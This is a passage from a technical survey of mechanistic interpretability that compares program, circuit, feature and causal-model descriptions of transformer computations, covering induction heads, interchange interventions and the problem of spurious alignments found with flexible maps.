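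Researchers can also model attention maps without trying to make the result readable. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a neural network to fill in hidden parts of the maps. The method uses the patterns it learns to predict whether a language model's output will be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy. Removing some of the heads it identifies improved Java code completion, but removing too many made performance collapse. The method can therefore help researchers choose which heads to study, although they would still need to write the programs or rules for those heads.

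## How programs compare with circuits, features and causal models

Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits or learned features rather than describing networks as programs. Some use causal models, which list variables and the functions that connect them. Induction is simple enough to describe in all four ways.

### Induction in four forms

On the string A B C A B, where the model should predict C, the descriptions are:

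| Form | Description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | previous-token head → keys of the induction head → output | what the heads record and compare |
| Feature graph | "C" at position 3 → "next token is C" at position 5 → output C | why position 5 reads from position 3, and what happens on other strings |
| Causal model | a previous-token variable for each position, a matching position and an answer, with a function for each | strings of other lengths, and where the network stores the variables |
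| Program | the three lines for `prev`, `match` and `next` | which components carry out each line |

A circuit consists of parts of the network, so a researcher can switch them off and see what changes. But an arrow between two heads in a circuit diagram doesn't show what information passes between them. In an induction circuit, for example, the researcher still has to work out that the earlier head records the previous token and that the induction head compares this record with the current token.

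The causal model includes that comparison, but its list of variables is fixed, with one previous-token variable per token, so it only covers inputs of one length. The program specifies how to write the causal model for any length, so researchers can test programs with the methods they use for causal models.

### Circuit discovery

To find a circuit, a researcher chooses a behaviour and a set of similar prompts. A standard example is indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The heads and feed-forward layers are the nodes of a graph. The researcher replaces the signal along a connection with its average over many prompts, or with its value from a different prompt. If the model's answer stays the same, the researcher removes the connection as unnecessary. The remaining connections form the circuit.

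Methods such as ACDC automate this search, and the decompiler for D-RASP uses similar pruning. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*), so researchers settle for a reasonably small one.

### Learned features and attribution graphs

Heads and neurons often do several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder looks for better ones. It turns a vector $h$ from the network into a longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector:

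$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

Basic training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes the activations $f_i$ towards zero. Because the list of activations is longer than the vector $h$, it can have separate entries for features that overlap in the network. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at texts that activate it.

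The result is a set of named quantities without rules connecting them. Attribution graphs add the connections. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the nodes of such a graph as the prompt tokens, the candidate next tokens, and every feature active at some layer and position.

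An edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. With a transcoder that writes to a single layer, the weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \mathbf{f}_s^\top J\, \mathbf{g}_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $\mathbf{f}_s$ is the direction it writes to, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads from. The matrix $J$ describes how a change travels from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes $J$ with the model's nonlinearities frozen, so the attention weights stay as they were on that prompt. This makes the path linear, so the contributions add up.

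When attention is frozen, the graph omits the main part of the induction algorithm, the comparison that finds the token to copy. The previous-token record at position 3 matters only because it makes position 5 attend there. With the attention weights fixed, changing the record has no effect through that head, so the graph has no edge for it. The graph still shows that C was copied from position 3.

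Attribution graphs also inherit the errors of their features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, includes error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct, so an important path through an error node has no readable label.

Many features have to be grouped and named before a person can follow a graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do this. The test covered one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignored each feature's layer and position and how features influence each other, all of which a programmer would need to know to write the rules.

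### Transformers with few nonzero weights

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes the network itself easier to describe by forcing most of its weights to zero during training, so that each component has few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuits that could perform a set of simple tasks, both in a sparse model and in an ordinary one that predicted text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers deleted a circuit's nodes and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

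Sometimes even a single weight has a clear role. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

Sparse models, like Transformer Programs, are trained to be easier to read, so they may not work the way an ordinary model does. OpenAI tries to connect sparse models to ordinary dense ones with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the layers of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. The aim is for any mixture of layers from the two models to predict text well. But unlike a Transformer Program, a sparse model doesn't convert to code. Its circuits are short lists of weights, and a person still has to infer the variables and rules from them.

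### Templates, lengths and scale

Huang and colleagues object that circuits are tied to one input template and length. This objection is strongest when a circuit has separate nodes for each position, but many circuits have only one node per head. The two-head diagram of induction, for example, is the same for 5 tokens and 5,000 because it leaves out which positions the heads read from. A program has to specify those positions.

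A circuit can also grow while the algorithm it implements stays the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that larger Pythia language models need more components for indirect object identification, although the underlying interpretation seems to stay the same. A program could describe the shared algorithm without listing the extra components.

The main reply is that circuits and features have been found in far larger models:

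| Approach | A large example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | answering multiple-choice questions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | features, without a full account of how they interact |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | one prompt at a time |
| Weight-sparse training | tens of millions of nonzero weights | simple tasks |
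| Python attention maps | Llama-3B | where some heads attend |
| Decompiling to D-RASP | GPT-2-style networks with up to four layers | everything the network does on its one task |

The methods differ in scale, but also in how much of a model they have to explain. A graph for one prompt can leave out nearly everything else the model has learned, whereas the decompiler has to reproduce a whole network on inputs of every tested length. It would be fairer to compare the graph with a program for a single behaviour in a large model.

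### A circuit rewritten as an algorithm

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, show how a person can get from a circuit to an algorithm. They studied compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. A shortened version of one of their prompts is:

```
question:  A S B
colours:   A = red, B = blue, D = pink
example:   B S D = pink blue pink
answer:    blue red blue
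```

S is an invented function. The example shows that it outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. Different prompts define different functions, so the model has to work out the pattern each time.

The model has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, each with two layers of eight heads. Tang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 prompts, and it answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. The test prompts combined colours and functions in new ways but used the same small set of symbols as the training prompts. This made the test easier than the one failed by the networks that Smolensky and colleagues trained, which used entirely new symbols.

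The algorithm that Tang and colleagues describe has three steps, which one can write as a program:

```
pattern(k) = slot, in the example, of the symbol for its k-th colour
slot(c)    = slot, in the question, of the symbol for colour c
output(k)  = the colour c where slot(c) equals pattern(k)
```

In the example, D (pink) is in slot 3 and B (blue) is in slot 1, so the pattern for "pink blue pink" is 3, 1, 3. In the question, A (red) is in slot 1 and B is in slot 3. Reading the colours off in the order 3, 1, 3 gives blue, red, blue, without using the meaning of S.

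Tang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards to find the heads responsible. One decoder head contributed most to the answer, and it attended to the correct colour more than 90% of the time for the first three output tokens. They then used path patching to find which earlier heads supplied that head's queries and keys. This method replaces one head's contribution to a later head with an average value, holds the later head's other inputs fixed, and measures the effect.

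Redundancy made this harder. If three heads supply the same information, removing one changes nothing, so the researchers kept one head at a time and removed the others. But if a later head depends on two different pieces of information, no single earlier head is enough, and it is better to remove one at a time and keep the rest. They needed this second approach for `pattern`, where the colour token "pink" gets the position of D from one head and the position of S from another to calculate a slot. A later head appears to compare the two positions.

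The main check swapped the position information for A and B at the start of the path that computes `slot`. If the program is right, the output head should then choose blue where it had chosen red. The head's attention did shift this way, while random shuffles of the positions had no such systematic effect. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, but it should have fallen much further if this path alone determined the answer. Two other decoder heads do similar work, and removing any single head barely affects the model's performance. The program therefore describes a real mechanism in the network, but the tested circuit is only part of how the network implements it.

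Tang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a second model with three encoder and three decoder layers, four heads per layer, and functions of up to five arguments. It reached 96.0% accuracy. One head performed the functions of two heads in the original model, so the circuit diagram changed but the algorithm stayed the same.

When Tang and colleagues changed "A S B" to "S A B", the network's performance dropped to chance. The network relies on the function symbol coming second, and a faithful program has to do the same, so this dependence on a template comes from the network and not from describing it as a circuit. Tang and colleagues also left the feed-forward layers out of their analysis and didn't measure how often the written algorithm gives the same answer as the network, including when the network is wrong.

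### Testing a program by swapping values

The position swap resembles a more general test called an interchange intervention. The researcher copies a value from one run of the network (the source) into another (the base), and makes the same change to the matching variable in the program. If the program describes the network's computation, the network and the program should give the same answer, even if that combination of values never occurs in a normal run.

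In an induction example, the base input is B C D E B and the correct prediction is C. In the source input, D C B E B, the previous-token records at positions 2 and 4 are D and B. If these two records replace the ones in the base run, the final B matches position 4 instead of position 2, so the induction program predicts E. The alternative algorithm, which finds the earlier B and moves one position to the right, doesn't use these records, so it still predicts C.

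In causal abstraction, a program is an abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched with parts of the network so that corresponding interventions on the two always have the same effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use this framework to describe patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in common terms.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which a network has to decide whether two pairs are alike in the sense that both match or neither does. The program checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A small network adapted from theirs takes four bits and calculates

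$$d_1 = |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad d_2 = |x_3 - x_4|, \qquad y = |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2).$$

It answers yes if $y \le 0$. The variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to $d_1 = 0$:

| Run | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $y$ | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Base with $d_1$ from the source | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes | yes |

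Both original answers are no, but after the swap neither pair matches, so the program predicts yes. The network agrees.

In a trained network, a variable rarely corresponds to a separate set of neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a map $\phi$, usually a rotation, that gives the hidden vector new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two runs and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers agree with the program's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new input pairs on which they agree.

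### Any algorithm for any network

The more freedom $\phi$ has, the easier it is to get a match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and practically any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different hidden vectors, that every output is reachable from each layer, that there are countably many inputs, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

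If every input has its own hidden vector, the vector determines the whole input, so a complicated enough map can extract any variable the algorithm uses. After the swap, the inverse map can send the altered state to a vector that happens to produce the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

Their experiments show that this can happen. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, using an algorithm with one variable for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, randomly initialized models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect matches throughout training. Accuracy with linear maps followed the model's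 actual learning much more closely.

But finding a map isn't always easy. On the task with two pairs, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item into a variable, even with a nonlinear map. The indirect-object maps also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A high score on familiar names can therefore reflect overfitting, so it is useful to test on new names too.

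Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare it to older arguments in philosophy that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. They argue that the network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm with a suitable map, because researchers can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with either. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

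This reply makes the difficulty a matter of evidence rather than definition. It gives researchers a reason to prefer simple maps, but it doesn't specify how simple they must be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variable linearly. The problem affects programs such as those in D-RASP less, because the decompiler calculates their variables from the network's weights instead of searching for a map that makes a chosen algorithm fit.

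### Linear maps can also mislead

In November 2026, a related group showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues) that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't rule out matches that combine two unrelated directions in a network. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output, but the network doesn't use the first to control the second.

Suppose a hidden vector has two relevant numbers. The gender of the subject is $g$, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and no later layer reads it. The number of the verb is $v$, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Both "The man" and "The woman" have $v = -1$. Now choose the coordinates

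$$u = g, \qquad w = v - g.$$

For "The man", $u = -1$ and $w = 0$. If we take $u = 1$ from "The woman" and keep $w = 0$, converting back gives $v = w + u = 1$, so the model now writes "are". After this intervention, the model appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but only because of how we chose the coordinates.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found it when the proposed variable was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B might have a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but with the more flexible map they found directions that changed the tens digit as expected.

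The model can apparently add without those directions. Removing them lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this test isn't conclusive. But similar maps could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a carry variable shouldn't do.

For a variable that the model actually uses, the direction that separates the inputs should also be the one that changes the output. The two directions roughly matched for subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, but were at right angles in the spurious cases. Plotting them is a useful check alongside interchange interventions.

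### When two programs count as the same

Even with sensible restrictions, a network may fit more than one program, and different networks may implement the same program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Whether two programs count as the same interpretation depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. The two programs for counting letters, for example, give the same totals, but in one each letter attends only to its matches and the start token, while in the other it attends to every position. Any network that implements one also implements the other if the only variable is the final count, but the programs are different if the attention targets are also variables. Sun and Toneva fix a level of detail before comparing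 interpretations, because without one the definition gives useless results.

Nobody can list every network that implements a program, so they estimate equivalence from samples. Given two models, their method makes variants of each by altering parts outside the relevant circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. It then checks whether the hidden vectors of a model are more like those of its own variant than like those of the other model. With $s$ as the number of times this is true in $n$ rounds, each with one comparison per model, the score is

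$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

The score is 0 if the method always tells the models apart ($s = 2n$) and close to 1 if it does no better than chance ($s \approx n$). This method separated sorting from counting in the 600 networks based on RASP programs.

Sun and Toneva also applied it to language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had found that the GPT-2 models solve indirect object identification in one way and the Pythia models in another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This suggests that an interpretation of Pythia-160M could apply to Pythia-2.8B, at least for this task. The agreement with the earlier studies isn't fully independent evidence, because the method used their circuits to make its variants. Pythia-160M also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 medium, for reasons that remain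 unclear.

A high score doesn't show what the shared algorithm is, so someone still has to find a program for one of the models. But if that program also applies to a much larger model that nobody can decompile directly, the score could greatly reduce the work.
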